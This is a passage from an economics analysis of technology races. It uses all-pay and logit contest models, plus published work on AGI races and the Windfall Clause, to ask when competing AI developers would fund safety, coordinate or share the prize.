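The results change if a disaster does more than destroy the prize. Suppose each firm also suffers a disaster cost of d = 4, perhaps because an accident damages its other products. The firm bears this cost whether it was winning or losing. Extra race effort can't reduce it, so the race itself goes on as before and each firm still expects zero from it. Its total expected payoff is

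−(1 − p(S)) × d − s_i.

A firm deciding alone adds safety until p′(S) × d = 1. In the example, this means 4/(1 + S)² = 1, so S = 1. Survival is 50 percent and total effort is 50. If the firms split the safety bill, each pays 0.25 and expects to lose 2 from disasters, for a payoff of −2.25.

A members' coordinator counts the disaster cost to all four firms, so it raises safety spending until 16/(1 + S)² = 1, or S = 3. Survival rises to 75 percent and total effort to 75. Each firm now expects to lose 1 from disasters and pays 0.75 for safety, so its expected payoff is −1.75.

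Coordination has added 25 to the effective prize, and the firms spend all 25 on racing. It has also reduced their combined disaster losses from 8 to 4 at an extra cost of 2, and they keep the net gain of 2. The firms spend the increase in the prize on racing because each can spend money to take the prize from the others, but they keep the benefit of avoiding a common loss because every firm gets it wherever it finishes.

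The value of the prize does not affect how much safety the firms buy. If V were 1,000, firms acting separately would still choose S = 1 and the coordinator would still choose S = 3, though the firms would spend ten times as much on the race. An advocate for safety would therefore have more success pointing to damage all the firms would suffer than to the size of the market they could lose.

Making only the winner pay for the damage from a disaster would not work in the same way. The expected bill would reduce the value of winning, and safety spending would raise it again. As long as the prize was still worth winning, the firms would spend the recovered value on the race, and their expected profit would again be zero.

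A firm with a negative payoff would leave the contest if leaving spared it the disaster cost. So the example applies to losses a firm would suffer even if it left, such as damage to its existing business.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about racing in a model where players choose when to act. A disaster loss common to all players cancels out of the equations that determine their timing, so fear of a shared disaster does not by itself slow the race.

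### When one contestant is stronger

Equal contestants are a special case. Suppose only two firms compete, and the prize, if it survives, is worth 100 to one and 64 to the other. The weaker firm will never spend more than 64p(S), because even a certain win wouldn't cover the cost. The stronger firm could win for certain by spending just above that amount and keep almost 36p(S). Baye and colleagues, citing an earlier result by Arye Hillman and John Riley, show that in equilibrium the stronger firm's expected payoff is exactly 36p(S) and the weaker firm's is zero.

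In equilibrium, the stronger firm is equally likely to choose any effort between zero and 64p(S). The weaker firm stays out 36 percent of the time and otherwise chooses its effort in the same way. Overall, it wins 32 percent of the time, just often enough to cover its average costs.

The stronger firm now has a reason to make the prize safer. If it pays for safety before the race, it spends until 36/(1 + S)² = 1, which gives S = 5. Survival is then 83 percent, total effort averages about 44, and the stronger firm keeps 30 − 5 = 25. A members' coordinator would also choose S = 5. The weaker firm expects zero with or without safety, so the stronger firm receives the group's whole gain and free-riding does not reduce safety spending.

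In a logit contest with r = 1 and the same two valuations, the stronger firm would keep about 37p(S) and the weaker firm about 10p(S). The stronger firm would buy 5.1 units of safety on its own, but a coordinator would buy 5.9 because it would also count the weaker firm's gain. The all-pay contest also has a small gap if each firm faces a disaster cost of 4, with the stronger firm buying 5.3 units and the coordinator 5.6.

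The weaker firm would be hard to persuade to split the cost. Its half of the bill for 5 units would be 2.5, and it would get nothing in return unless it also fears a disaster cost.

If the weaker firm catches up, safety falls. If its valuation rises from 64 to 84, the stronger firm keeps only 16p(S) and buys 3 units. Once the weaker firm values the prize at 99 or more, the stronger firm buys none. A third firm that values the prize less than both stays out of the race, so only the gap between the top two matters. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) also finds that close rivals are dangerous, but in its account states that learn they are nearly level cut safety drastically to win. In the all-pay example, cutting safety doesn't help anyone win, and the stronger firm buys less safety because it expects to keep too little of the prize.

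### Investing in one's own chances

Firms can also spend money before a race to make themselves stronger. *Contests with Investment* (Münster, 2006) studies two equal players who can each invest in lowering their own cost of effort before an all-pay contest. If the players see each other's investments, there can be an equilibrium in which only one invests. Its rival then competes less hard, and the investor keeps part of the prize. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise their investments and together use up the whole prize.

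Safety spending can't create this kind of lead because it raises every firm's valuation. Suppose several equal firms each value the effective prize at 80. A firm that raised only its own valuation to 90 would keep 10 before paying for the investment, but if it made the prize safer and everyone's valuation rose to 90, it would keep nothing. A firm with money to spend before the race would therefore rather invest in beating its rivals than in protecting the prize.

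In related models, effort in the race also increases the prize. In Bos and Ranger (2013), *All-Pay Auctions with Polynomial Rewards*, a firm that works harder on a product is more likely to win and also has a better product to sell. The weaker of two firms still has an expected payoff of zero. Suppose the basic prize is 50, and each unit of effort adds 0.2 to the prize if the weaker firm wins and 0.4 if the stronger one does. The weaker firm can spend at most 62.5 without losing money if it wins. At that effort, the stronger firm would make 50 + 25 − 62.5 = 12.5, which is its equilibrium payoff.

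Betto and Thomas (2024), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, allow the prize's value to depend on the rival's effort as well. In one example, two lobbyists give money to the same candidate. Each donation makes the candidate more likely to win office, which makes political favours worth more to both lobbyists. Betto and Thomas prove that any two-player contest in their class has a single equilibrium, and that two equal players both have an expected payoff of zero. A player with higher costs and a lower valuation can earn more than its opponent, so it may be hard to tell in advance which contestant has a reason to pay for a more valuable prize.

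### Choosing safety and effort at the same time

A members' coordinator that sets safety while the firms choose their race effort leaves its members worse off than one that sets it beforehand. It again takes race effort as given and buys 9 units. The firms expect an effective prize of 90 and together spend an average of 90 on the race. They also pay for the safety, so each firm's average payoff is −2.25. With a disaster cost of 4 each, the coordinator buys about 9.8 units and each firm's payoff is about −2.8, lower than if the firms had set safety separately before the race. As in the logit contest, the coordinator harms its members because it can't commit to spending less.

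If equal firms choose both safety and effort for themselves, they still expect a payoff of zero when only the prize is at stake. In any equilibrium where all firms use the same strategy, the lowest effort a firm ever makes can win only in a tie with all the others. If the prize were worth anything in such a tie, a firm could win it outright by spending slightly more, so the tie would not be part of an equilibrium. A firm therefore gains nothing from the race at its lowest effort. It can't expect to lose money either, because it could spend nothing. A firm that randomises must expect the same payoff from every choice it uses, so its expected payoff is zero.

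The argument does not establish that such an equilibrium exists or how much safety it would provide, so the following is only a sketch. A firm that plans a large effort will probably win, which gives it a reason to spend on safety, while a firm that plans a small effort has little reason to. With the baseline numbers, each firm would spend nothing on effort or safety about 22 percent of the time, and otherwise its safety spending would rise with its effort. Survival would vary from one race to the next, depending on how much the firms happened to spend.

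Two published proofs cover similar cases, but neither covers four firms that can buy safety separately from speed. Münster shows that two equal players who hide their investments from each other use up the whole prize, but those investments help only the investor. In the model by Betto and Thomas, each player makes a single choice that affects both who wins and the prize, and the proof that there is only one equilibrium fails with more than two players.

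### Limits on racing

Equal firms expect to gain nothing because they can always outspend one another until the prize is used up. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models a contest in which players pay for each draw from a pool of possible results, and the highest accepted result wins. Competition uses up the whole prize if players can search as long as they like, but they keep some of it if the number of draws is limited.

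A cap on race effort has a similar effect in the baseline example. If the cap is 15 and the effective prize is 80, every firm spends 15, because one that spends less is certain to lose. Each firm then wins one time in four and keeps 5 on average before paying for safety.

Since the firms are at the cap, they can't spend any further increase in the prize on racing, and each keeps a quarter of it. If they set safety separately before the race, they choose S = 4 and keep 4 each after paying for it. A members' coordinator chooses S = 9, which raises the amount each keeps to 5.25. Without the cap, the firms gained nothing from coordination. A safety body may therefore need some other limit on race spending before its members have a reason to support it.

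### Naudé and Dimitri's race to artificial general intelligence

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, apply contest theory to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI whose abilities would be as broad as a human's. They call their model an all-pay contest, because losers don't get their investment back. But the highest investment does not win for certain. Team i succeeds with probability

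a_i × x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j),

where x_i and x_j are the two teams' investments. The constant a_i is the best chance of success that team i's technology allows, and b_i measures how difficult the research is for it. This is closer to a logit contest with an added chance that nobody wins.

The teams also have the unusual objective of maximizing their chance of winning, subject only to not losing money on average. Each team therefore keeps investing until its expected profit is zero. If the prize is 100 and a unit of investment costs 1, team i reaches this limit when the two teams' total investment is 100a_i − b_i. The team with the higher limit can keep investing after the other has reached its own, so only that team takes part.

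Suppose a is 0.8 for the first team and 0.6 for the second, and b is 10 for both. The first team's limit is 70 and the second's is 50. The first team invests 70, has a 70 percent chance of success and breaks even on average. The second stays out. Naudé and Dimitri generalise this to any number of teams and conclude that few are ever likely to compete for AGI, which they consider good for safety.

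That conclusion depends on what the teams want. If the first team maximises profit instead, it invests less and the second team can compete. With the same numbers, Naudé and Dimitri's formulas give an investment of 15 for the first team and 35 for the second. The second team, though weaker, is now more likely to win, with a 35 percent chance against the first team's 20 percent. The first team earns 5 on average, and the chance that either team succeeds falls from 70 to 55 percent.

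Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize for a team that builds something useful but falls short of AGI. Such a prize raises the expected return on research, so teams invest more and AGI becomes more likely. Naudé and Dimitri argue that the extra investment would improve the research but also make public control more urgent. They suggest that governments could offer intermediate prizes through public procurement, with safety conditions attached, and tax the winner more heavily the less friendly its AGI was. In the example, a 50 percent tax on the prize would reduce the first team's investment from 70 to 30 but its chance of success only from 70 to 60 percent. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, again emphasise the teams' goals and the possibility of a second prize.

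The 2018 model has no safety spending and no disaster. It assumes that more investment produces better research, and friendliness is only a score that the government uses to set the tax. The model can therefore show how a policy changes who enters and how much they invest, but not whether teams would neglect safety or what a central safety budget would do. Its profits are also zero for a different reason than in the all-pay contest. Naudé and Dimitri's teams are willing to spend all their expected winnings to improve their chances, while competition forces profit-maximising firms in an all-pay contest to spend that much.

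### Models with a shared catastrophe

No published model seems to compare separate and central choices of safety spending in both logit and all-pay contests. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) comes closest. In its model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which improves the player's chance of winning under Tullock's formula. They also raise the risk of a catastrophe for everyone, which depends only on the least careful player's choice. Polborn knew of no earlier contest model in which effort affected both who wins and the chance of a catastrophe.

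In Polborn's model, a player who is more careful than the least careful one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in any equilibrium without randomisation, all players are equally reckless, and the player who cares most about winning determines how reckless they can be. The pressure to loosen restrictions grows in proportion to how decisive the contest is. If a small lead is decisive enough, every player drops all optional restrictions, even if the prize is tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe. More competitors can reduce the pressure, because a small lead over many rivals changes the odds less. When the value of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, the pressure is about 30 percent stronger with two players than with four.

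Polborn does not model a coordinator, but if one set the same restrictions for n equal players, each player's chance of winning would stay at 1/n. Looser restrictions would only add risk, so the coordinator would choose a level with no risk of catastrophe. Players gain more from coordination when the contest is more decisive, because they would otherwise have been more reckless.

This is the opposite of the result for an all-pay race in which safety is set beforehand and only the prize is at stake. In that case, equal firms gain nothing from coordination. The two models differ in what the coordinator controls. In Polborn's model, a player competes by loosening its restrictions, without spending anything, so a coordinator that sets the restrictions also stops the race. In the all-pay example, the coordinator sets only the safety budget, and the firms can still outspend one another. Whether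 a decisive race makes coordination more or less valuable to the contestants therefore depends on whether the safety rules also limit how they compete.

Other models cover part of the comparison. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) includes a choice of safety and a disaster cost for each player, but uses only the logit rule. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise joint profit, but studies when they release an AI system. Competing firms may release too early to get ahead, or wait too long to learn from a rival's experience. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, they race even though they expect to be worse off if AGI arrives. Equal firms in the all-pay contest can also lose money on average,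 but only because of safety spending and disaster costs, since their average gain from the race itself is zero.

The table compares the two forms for four equal firms in the baseline example, with r = 1 in the logit contest. The firms split all safety spending equally, and this spending comes before the race in every row but the last. With a disaster cost of 4 in the logit contest, each firm adds 4p(S) to the 6.25p(S) it keeps from the race, and the coordinator sums these gains across the four firms.

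| Arrangement | Logit: safety | Logit: total effort | Logit: payoff each | All-pay: safety | All-pay: total effort | All-pay: payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms, prize only | 1.5 | 45 | 3.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Members' coordinator, prize only | 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public mandate of S = 4, prize only | 4 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 80 | −1 |
| Separate firms, disaster cost of 4 | 2.2 | 51.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 50 | −2.25 |
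| Members' coordinator, disaster cost of 4 | 5.4 | 63.3 | 3.3 | 3 | 75 | −1.75 |
| Same-time members' coordinator, prize only | 9 | 67.5 | 3.375 | 9 | 90 | −2.25 |

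## Dividing the prize among the contestants

Equal firms in an all-pay contest expect no net gain from the race, so they won't pay to make the prize safer. They would have a reason to pay if the losers also received something when the prize survived. Suppose the firms agree before the race to split a fraction a of the surviving prize equally among all n of them and give the rest to the winner.

### Racing for the winner's part

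If the effective prize is W, a loser receives aW/n and the winner receives aW/n + (1 − a)W. The most a firm can gain by racing is the difference, (1 − a)W, so firms race as they would for a winner-takes-all prize of that size. Baranski and Goel similarly subtract the last prize from all the others when prizes are awarded by rank, because every contestant is sure of getting at least that much.

The earlier formulas then apply to the smaller prize. In the all-pay contest, total effort averages (1 − a)W, and each firm expects to keep aW/n before paying for safety. In the logit contest with r = 1, total effort is (1 − a)(n − 1)W/n, and each firm keeps

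aW/n + (1 − a)W/n².

Equal firms in an all-pay contest now have a stake in survival. If safety is set before the race, firms deciding separately add safety until p′(S) × V × a/n = 1, while a members' coordinator continues until p′(S) × V × a = 1. In the baseline example with a = 1/4, separate firms stop when 6.25/(1 + S)² = 1, which gives S = 1.5. Together they spend an average of 45 on the race, and each firm's payoff is 3.375. The coordinator stops when 25/(1 + S)² = 1, which gives S = 4. Average race spending rises to 60 and each firm's payoff rises to 4.

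These are the same figures as in the logit contest with r = 1 and no sharing, where four firms use up three quarters of the prize in the race and keep a quarter between them. In the all-pay contest, they would use up the whole prize without sharing, but if they agree to share a quarter of it, they keep that quarter. With n firms and r = 1, the logit contest leaves them 1/n of the prize, so the two cases match whenever a = 1/n, for any survival function. More generally, a logit contest leaves the firms a fraction 1 − r(n − 1)/n of the prize, and sharing that fraction in an all-pay contest gives the same averages. For four firms, sharing half the prize corresponds to r = 2/3.

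A sharing agreement therefore gives firms the same interest in safety as a race with more luck. Only the averages match, because all-pay firms randomise and their total spending varies from race to race. For separate firms, the match also requires choosing safety spending before effort, since an all-pay firm's safety spending would otherwise rise with its planned effort.

### Why prizes for runners-up are different

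Paying several winners affects spending differently from paying everyone. An all-pay contest with four equal firms and a secure budget of 100 might offer three prizes of 33.3 and nothing for last place. Baranski and Goel's formulas show that the firms still spend 100 between them on average, competing not to come last, and expect a payoff of zero. With a = 0.4, the last firm receives 10 and average total spending falls to 60.

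Runner-up prizes can even increase effort. Baranski and Goel show that if each further unit of effort costs more than the one before, equal prizes for all but the last contestant produce the most effort. But when each contestant has a constant unit cost that only they know, moving money from a lower prize to the top prize increases effort, so runner-up prizes reduce it.

*A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest* (Leppälä, 2021) models interest groups competing for benefits that several of them can win at once. Having more than one winner raises total effort, which is highest when the expected number of winners is half the number of contestants. An agreement meant to reduce racing should therefore guarantee a payment to the firm that does worst.

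### Sharing compared with coordination

Sharing more of the prize makes each firm willing to buy more safety, but it doesn't end free-riding. When a = 1, nobody races because there is nothing extra to win. Each firm still receives only a quarter of the benefit of its own safety spending, so firms acting separately stop at S = 4. A members' coordinator buys 9 units and achieves the same result as the planner who stops the race.

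The table shows the all-pay contest with the baseline numbers. The firms set safety before the race and split its cost equally.

| Shared fraction a | Separate firms: safety | Total effort | Payoff each | Members' coordinator: safety | Total effort | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 33 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 62 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 45 | 3.4 | 4 | 60 | 4 |
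| 0.5 | 2.5 | 36 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 43 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 19 | 9 | 0 | 20.25 |

Race effort rises at first because disaster is certain in this example unless someone pays for safety, and a little sharing gives the firms a prize worth racing for. Among separate firms, effort peaks at 45 when a = 1/4, then falls as the winner's share shrinks.

Coordination adds more when the firms share more of the prize, because they lose less of the safer prize to racing. It is worth about 0.6 to each firm at a = 1/4, 0.9 at a = 1/2 and 1.25 at a = 1. Sharing also makes it less important for the coordinator to commit to safety before the race. A coordinator that sets safety during the race buys 9 units at any a. Its members do as well as separate firms that set safety before the race when a = 1/4, and better when a is higher.

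In the logit contest with r = 1, either sharing the whole prize or coordinating safety spending raises survival from 60 to 80 percent, and doing both raises it to 90 percent. The firms would prefer full sharing without coordination, which leaves each with 19, to coordination without sharing, which leaves each with 4.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models AI labs that choose how fast to develop, and separates the effect of the contest for the prize from that of the danger each lab imposes on the others. Together, these effects create a gap in catastrophe risk between racing labs and labs under a common rule. Removing the contest closes more than 90 percent of this gap if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent of it if that risk is 25 percent. The danger labs impose on each other accounts for the rest. These shares depend on which problem is removed first.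 Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the higher-risk case and 44 percent in the lower-risk case.

### When one firm is stronger

A strong firm may lose from an equal split, but both firms gain in the earlier two-firm all-pay contest, where the prize is worth 100 to one firm and 64 to the other. Without sharing, the stronger firm keeps 36p(S) and the weaker firm gets nothing. With an equal split, the stronger firm receives 50p(S) and the weaker firm 32p(S).

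If the prize is worth only 40 to the weaker firm, the stronger one gets 60p(S) by racing and 50p(S) from an equal split. In general, the stronger firm loses from equal sharing when it values the prize more than twice as much as its rival.

Sharing can then reduce safety as well. When the firms set safety separately, the stronger firm pays for all of it. An agreement to share half the prize reduces that firm's stake from 60p(S) to 55p(S), so it buys 6.4 units of safety instead of 6.7. A coordinator would buy more than before, about 7.1 units, because the weaker firm now has a stake of 10p(S), which raises the joint stake to 65p(S).

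### When effort creates the prize

Full sharing looks ideal in the baseline example because all race effort is wasted. If effort also produces the technology, a firm that is paid the same whatever it does has too little reason to work. In Chung's square-root example, the prize is twice the square root of total effort X, and the best total is 1. Suppose n identical contestants split a fraction a equally and compete for the rest in a logit contest with r = 1. Each contestant's best choice then leads to

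√X = (a + (1 − a)(2n − 1))/n.

With four contestants and no sharing, total effort X is about 3.1 and the prize is 3.5, leaving the contestants a combined surplus of about 0.44. With full sharing, effort falls to about 0.06 and the prize to 0.5, so the surplus is again about 0.44. The contestants work far too much without sharing and far too little with full sharing. Sharing half the prize gives X = 1 and the largest possible surplus, which is also 1. In this example, one half is the best fraction to share for any number of contestants.

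Amartya Sen found in 1966 that the right mix of equal and proportional sharing leads identical workers to supply the efficient amount of effort. Beviá and Corchón (2007), in *Cooperative Production and Efficiency*, show that this result depends on the workers being identical. If their preferences can differ widely, the usual sharing rules guarantee efficient effort only when output is proportional to input, in which case working together has no advantage. Firms with different costs or aims therefore can't expect a single mix of equal and proportional sharing to make everyone's effort efficient.

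### Winning for its own sake

A firm can share money with its rivals more easily than it can share the prestige of being first. Suppose the four baseline firms share all the money equally, but winning is worth an extra 50 to the winner as long as the technology survives. In an all-pay contest, they still race for an effective prize of 50p(S). If they choose safety separately, together they buy 4 units and spend 40 on the race on average, while with a coordinator they buy 9 units and spend 45.

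The firms buy as much safety as they did when only money mattered, because on average they spend the full value of the prestige competing for it. It is as if they were racing for a prize of 150 and sharing two thirds of it. The agreement still protects their incentive to pay for safety, but it no longer stops them from racing.

### Promises and outsiders

The winner has a strong motive to break the agreement. If the prize survives, it is worth 100, and a winner that promised to share a quarter of it owes each of its three rivals 6.25, or 18.75 in total. A winner that promised to share all of it owes them 75. The promises that would calm the race most therefore also require the winner to give up the most.

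If the firms expect the winner to keep its promise with probability k, they behave as though the shared fraction were k × a. If they think a promise to share everything has a one-in-four chance of being kept, it has the same effect as a reliable promise to share a quarter. If no firm believes the promise, equal firms in an all-pay contest again spend nothing on safety. The firms could reduce this problem by exchanging shares in one another before the race, so that each already owns part of whatever the winner earns.

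A firm may also do better by refusing to sign. Suppose three of the four baseline firms agree to split the prize equally if any of them wins, while the fourth stays out and keeps the whole prize if it wins. In a logit contest with r = 1, each member gets only W/3 if the group wins, so the members together spend W/16. The outsider spends 3W/16 and wins three times out of four. Its expected payoff, net of spending, is 9W/16, while each member's is W/16, the same as with no agreement.

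The outsider's large stake leads it to pay for safety. If the firms set safety separately before the race, it buys 6.5 units by itself, which raises survival to 87 percent, and it ends up with about 42. It would have 19 if all four firms shared fully without coordinating. The members want this fourth firm to join, but it wants to stay out.

Baik (2016), in *Endogenous Group Formation in Contests*, lets players choose whether to form groups whose members share the prize under a binding agreement. Outsiders can't see how a group divides the prize, because the group keeps its rule private or nobody can verify what it announces. Players who stay independent expect to gain more than members of any group, and groups form only when the contest has four players or fewer. Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, finds that the rules groups use to share a prize affect how much of it they waste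 competing.

### Newcomers who want a share

Dividing the prize equally among all contestants would attract firms that have no hope of winning. Suppose any firm can earn 3 elsewhere, and a coordinator has made the effective prize 90. Four firms sharing it equally would receive 22.5 each. If newcomers also get equal shares and don't help pay for safety, firms keep joining until there are 30, each receiving 3. The original four have then lost most of the benefit of ending the race, and the 26 newcomers have given up a total of 78 in earnings elsewhere without making the prize any larger.

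In *Simultaneous Contests with Equal Sharing Allocation of Prizes*, Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022) study a related arrangement in which everyone who meets a standard receives the same amount. When the total prize is fixed, each additional winner reduces the others' shares. They show that if meeting the standard is costly, the efficient outcome can be arbitrarily many times better than the equilibrium.

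The firms could restrict the shares to a fixed list of members. That would keep out firms that only want a payment, but a serious competitor could still enter the race without promising to share. The agreement needs to bind such a competitor without rewarding firms just for entering.

### The Windfall Clause

A Windfall Clause is a commitment by AI developers to donate a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask whether the clause would also make development safer.

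The donations go to causes instead of rivals, so their effect depends on how much the firms care about those causes. If each of the four baseline firms valued a donated unit of money at a quarter of a unit of its own, no matter which firm donated it, a pledge would have the same effect as an equal split. If the firms did not value the donations at all, the pledge would only make the prize smaller. In the logit contest with r = 1 and safety set first, a pledge of half the prize would then reduce separate firms' safety spending from 1.5 to about 0.8.

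Bova and colleagues use a different model, based on one by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, safety slows a firm down and only the winner's safety matters. A firm values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. "Enmity", e, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, so a loser's payoff is 1 − e if the technology is safe. "Donation enmity", written here as g, does the same for donations, so if g = 0.4, giving the whole prize to good causes is worth 0.6 to every firm.

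When the firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's level of safety is its lead over the second firm divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the winner pledges a fraction t of the prize, it replaces e in this formula with

e × (1 − t)/(1 − t × g).

The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the leader is willing to give up more of its lead for safety. If g = 1, meaning that firms regard donations as no better than a disaster, the pledge has no effect on safety.

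With a lead of 0.1, e = 0.5 and g = 0.4, the technology is safe with probability 20 percent if there is no clause. A pledge of half the prize raises this to 32 percent, and a pledge of 87 percent makes the technology completely safe. The larger pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.65 and the other firm's from 0.1 to 0.59. The leader comes out ahead because avoiding a disaster is worth more to it than the share of the prize it gives up.

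Bova and colleagues call this a late clause because the firms sign it after learning who leads. An early clause, signed before they know, guarantees full safety only if the firms pledge the entire windfall. The lead could turn out to be very small, and any advantage left to the winner would then tempt it to cut safety.

A firm gains by joining the early clause if a safe technology with all profits donated is worth more to it than its average payoff from the unrestricted race. The main example has two firms, e = 0.5, and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, on a scale where full safety costs 1. The race ends in disaster 23 percent of the time, and each firm's average payoff is 0.58. The firms therefore gain from a full pledge if g is below about 0.42. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to about 0.67. Firms might then sign even if they would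 rather see a rival win than donate the money.

To deal with firms that would prefer to stay out, Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. Each firm then compares a race where everyone has pledged with one where nobody has. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct legal proceedings and keep the money.

They also argue that firms would rarely want to abandon an early clause after learning their positions, because firms that know their positions often have a stronger incentive to sign a late one. But the late clause can require a smaller pledge, and under their formulas a leader often gains by leaving a full early pledge. In the two-firm example with g = 0.4, the leader's payoff under the full pledge is 0.6. Without the clause, it would get more than that whenever its lead exceeded 0.3, which happens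 about 72 percent of the time. An early clause can therefore benefit both firms on average and still need outside enforcement once one is ahead.

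## When safety costs speed or depends on who wins

In the baseline example, a firm can buy more safety without slowing down. But if a developer has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of computers, moving engineers to accident prevention leaves fewer people working to finish first.

### A fixed budget for safety and speed

Suppose each of the four baseline firms has a fixed budget of 5 units, which it can spend only on safety and race effort. Firm i spends s_i on safety and the remaining 5 − s_i on race effort. It spends the whole budget however it divides it, so it maximises its expected prize, q_i × p(S) × V.

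With r = 1, moving a little money from the race to safety raises the survival probability at the proportional rate p′(S)/p(S). It lowers the firm's chance of winning at the proportional rate 1/x_i − 1/X. The firm moves money until the two rates are equal. When n equal firms all do this, each has race effort X/n, and the condition becomes

p′(S)/p(S) = (n − 1)/X.

In the baseline example, the left side is 1/(S(1 + S)) and total race effort is 20 − S. With four firms, this gives

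3S(1 + S) = 20 − S,

so S = 2 and total effort is 18. Each firm spends 0.5 on safety and 4.5 on the race. Survival is 67 percent, and each firm expects to receive 16.7.

The prize V does not appear in the condition. A larger prize makes speed and safety more valuable in the same proportion, so the firms have no reason to change the split. If they could keep unspent money, this would hold only for prizes above 36, because they would not spend the whole budget for a smaller prize.

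A members' coordinator would move nearly everything to safety. The firms' joint payoff is now p(S) × V, which rises with every unit moved from the race to safety, and a token amount of effort is enough to pick a winner. With S close to 20, the probability of survival is 95 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 23.8. Total effort falls from 18 to almost nothing. In the logit contest with separate spending, total effort instead rose from 45 to 60 when a coordinator set safety first.

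The reversal happens because the firms' total spending is fixed. Race effort is then whatever safety leaves over, so a coordinator that sets one also sets the other. If firms could enlarge their budgets, the reversal could disappear even though safety and speed still competed for money inside each firm. At S = 2, another unit of race effort would bring a firm about 2.8, so it would borrow at a cost of 1 until each firm had 16 units. The firms would then choose S = 4 and total effort of 60, as they did when they paid for safety and race effort separately and at the same time. A safety body can therefore count on less race effort only if firms can't quickly find more money, staff or computers.

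Even a fixed stock of resources may have a third use besides safety and speed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab takes the computing power for safety research from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If development at full speed would have a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, this safety research lowers that chance to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. But in Gan's model, a regulator imposes the allocation on the lab. A lab with rivals might prefer to take the same computing power from its customers and use it for capability research.

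Fixed budgets also change the effect of decisiveness. The right side of the condition becomes r(n − 1)/X, so a more decisive contest always means less safety. With r = 2, the four firms spend 1.33 on safety and survival falls to 57 percent. As r grows without limit, safety spending falls toward zero. The coordinator's outcome does not change with r, so the value of coordination to each firm rises from 7.1 at r = 1 to 9.5 at r = 2. In the all-pay contest with separate spending, coordination was worth nothing to equal firms when only the prize was at stake.

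### Splitting resources among more firms

Suppose the same 20 units belong to two firms with 10 each. The condition becomes S(1 + S) = 20 − S, so S is about 3.6 and survival is 78 percent. With ten firms of 2 units each, S is about 1 and survival is 51 percent. Small firms put a larger share of their units into speed because a unit of race effort raises a small firm's chance of winning by a larger proportion than a large firm's, while a unit of safety raises survival by the same proportion whichever firm provides it.

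Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the race to AGI. In their model, investing in speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI. Splitting the industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous.

Firms in the three researchers' model race at a loss once the market passes a critical size. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so the firm may as well try to win.

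The fixed-budget example has a similar threshold if each firm also suffers a disaster cost d. The condition for the split becomes

p′(S)/p(S) = (n − 1)V / (X(V + nd)).

The size of the prize now matters, and a larger one reduces safety. Suppose d = 100, so a disaster costs each firm the value of the whole prize. Four firms sharing the pool of 20 units spend 4.6 on safety, and each expects a payoff of 2.6. If five firms share the same pool, safety spending falls to 4.4 and each expects to lose 2.4. All five would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a firm that quit and took its money with it would expect to lose 20, because it would still face the disaster cost with no chance of the prize.

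More resources per firm always bring AGI closer in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but their effect on danger changes sign at the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy article, extra resources can improve safety, especially where there are few competitors, because firms can then work on both safety and capability. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also see a case for a safety-first government project, which could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

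### When more competitors make a race safer

A year earlier, Polborn, the third researcher on that project, had published a model in which competitors beyond the second can reduce recklessness. A single developer would choose a safer level than competing developers do, so safety falls when a second one enters. Each additional developer then makes the best equilibrium safer or leaves it unchanged, provided that no developer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe.

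In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises in proportion to how loosely the players restrict their technology, and winning is worth a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. With a decisiveness of 3, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two players, 5.2 percent with four and 2.6 percent with ten. With a decisiveness of 30, the probabilities are 42, 35 and 21 percent.

Each player in this model sets its own restrictions, and a newcomer takes no resources from the others. A catastrophe also harms each player equally badly no matter how many players there are. Another competitor therefore makes a small lead less useful but barely reduces anyone's fear of disaster. By contrast, in the fixed-budget example without a disaster cost, a firm can lose only its share of the prize, and that share shrinks as more firms compete.

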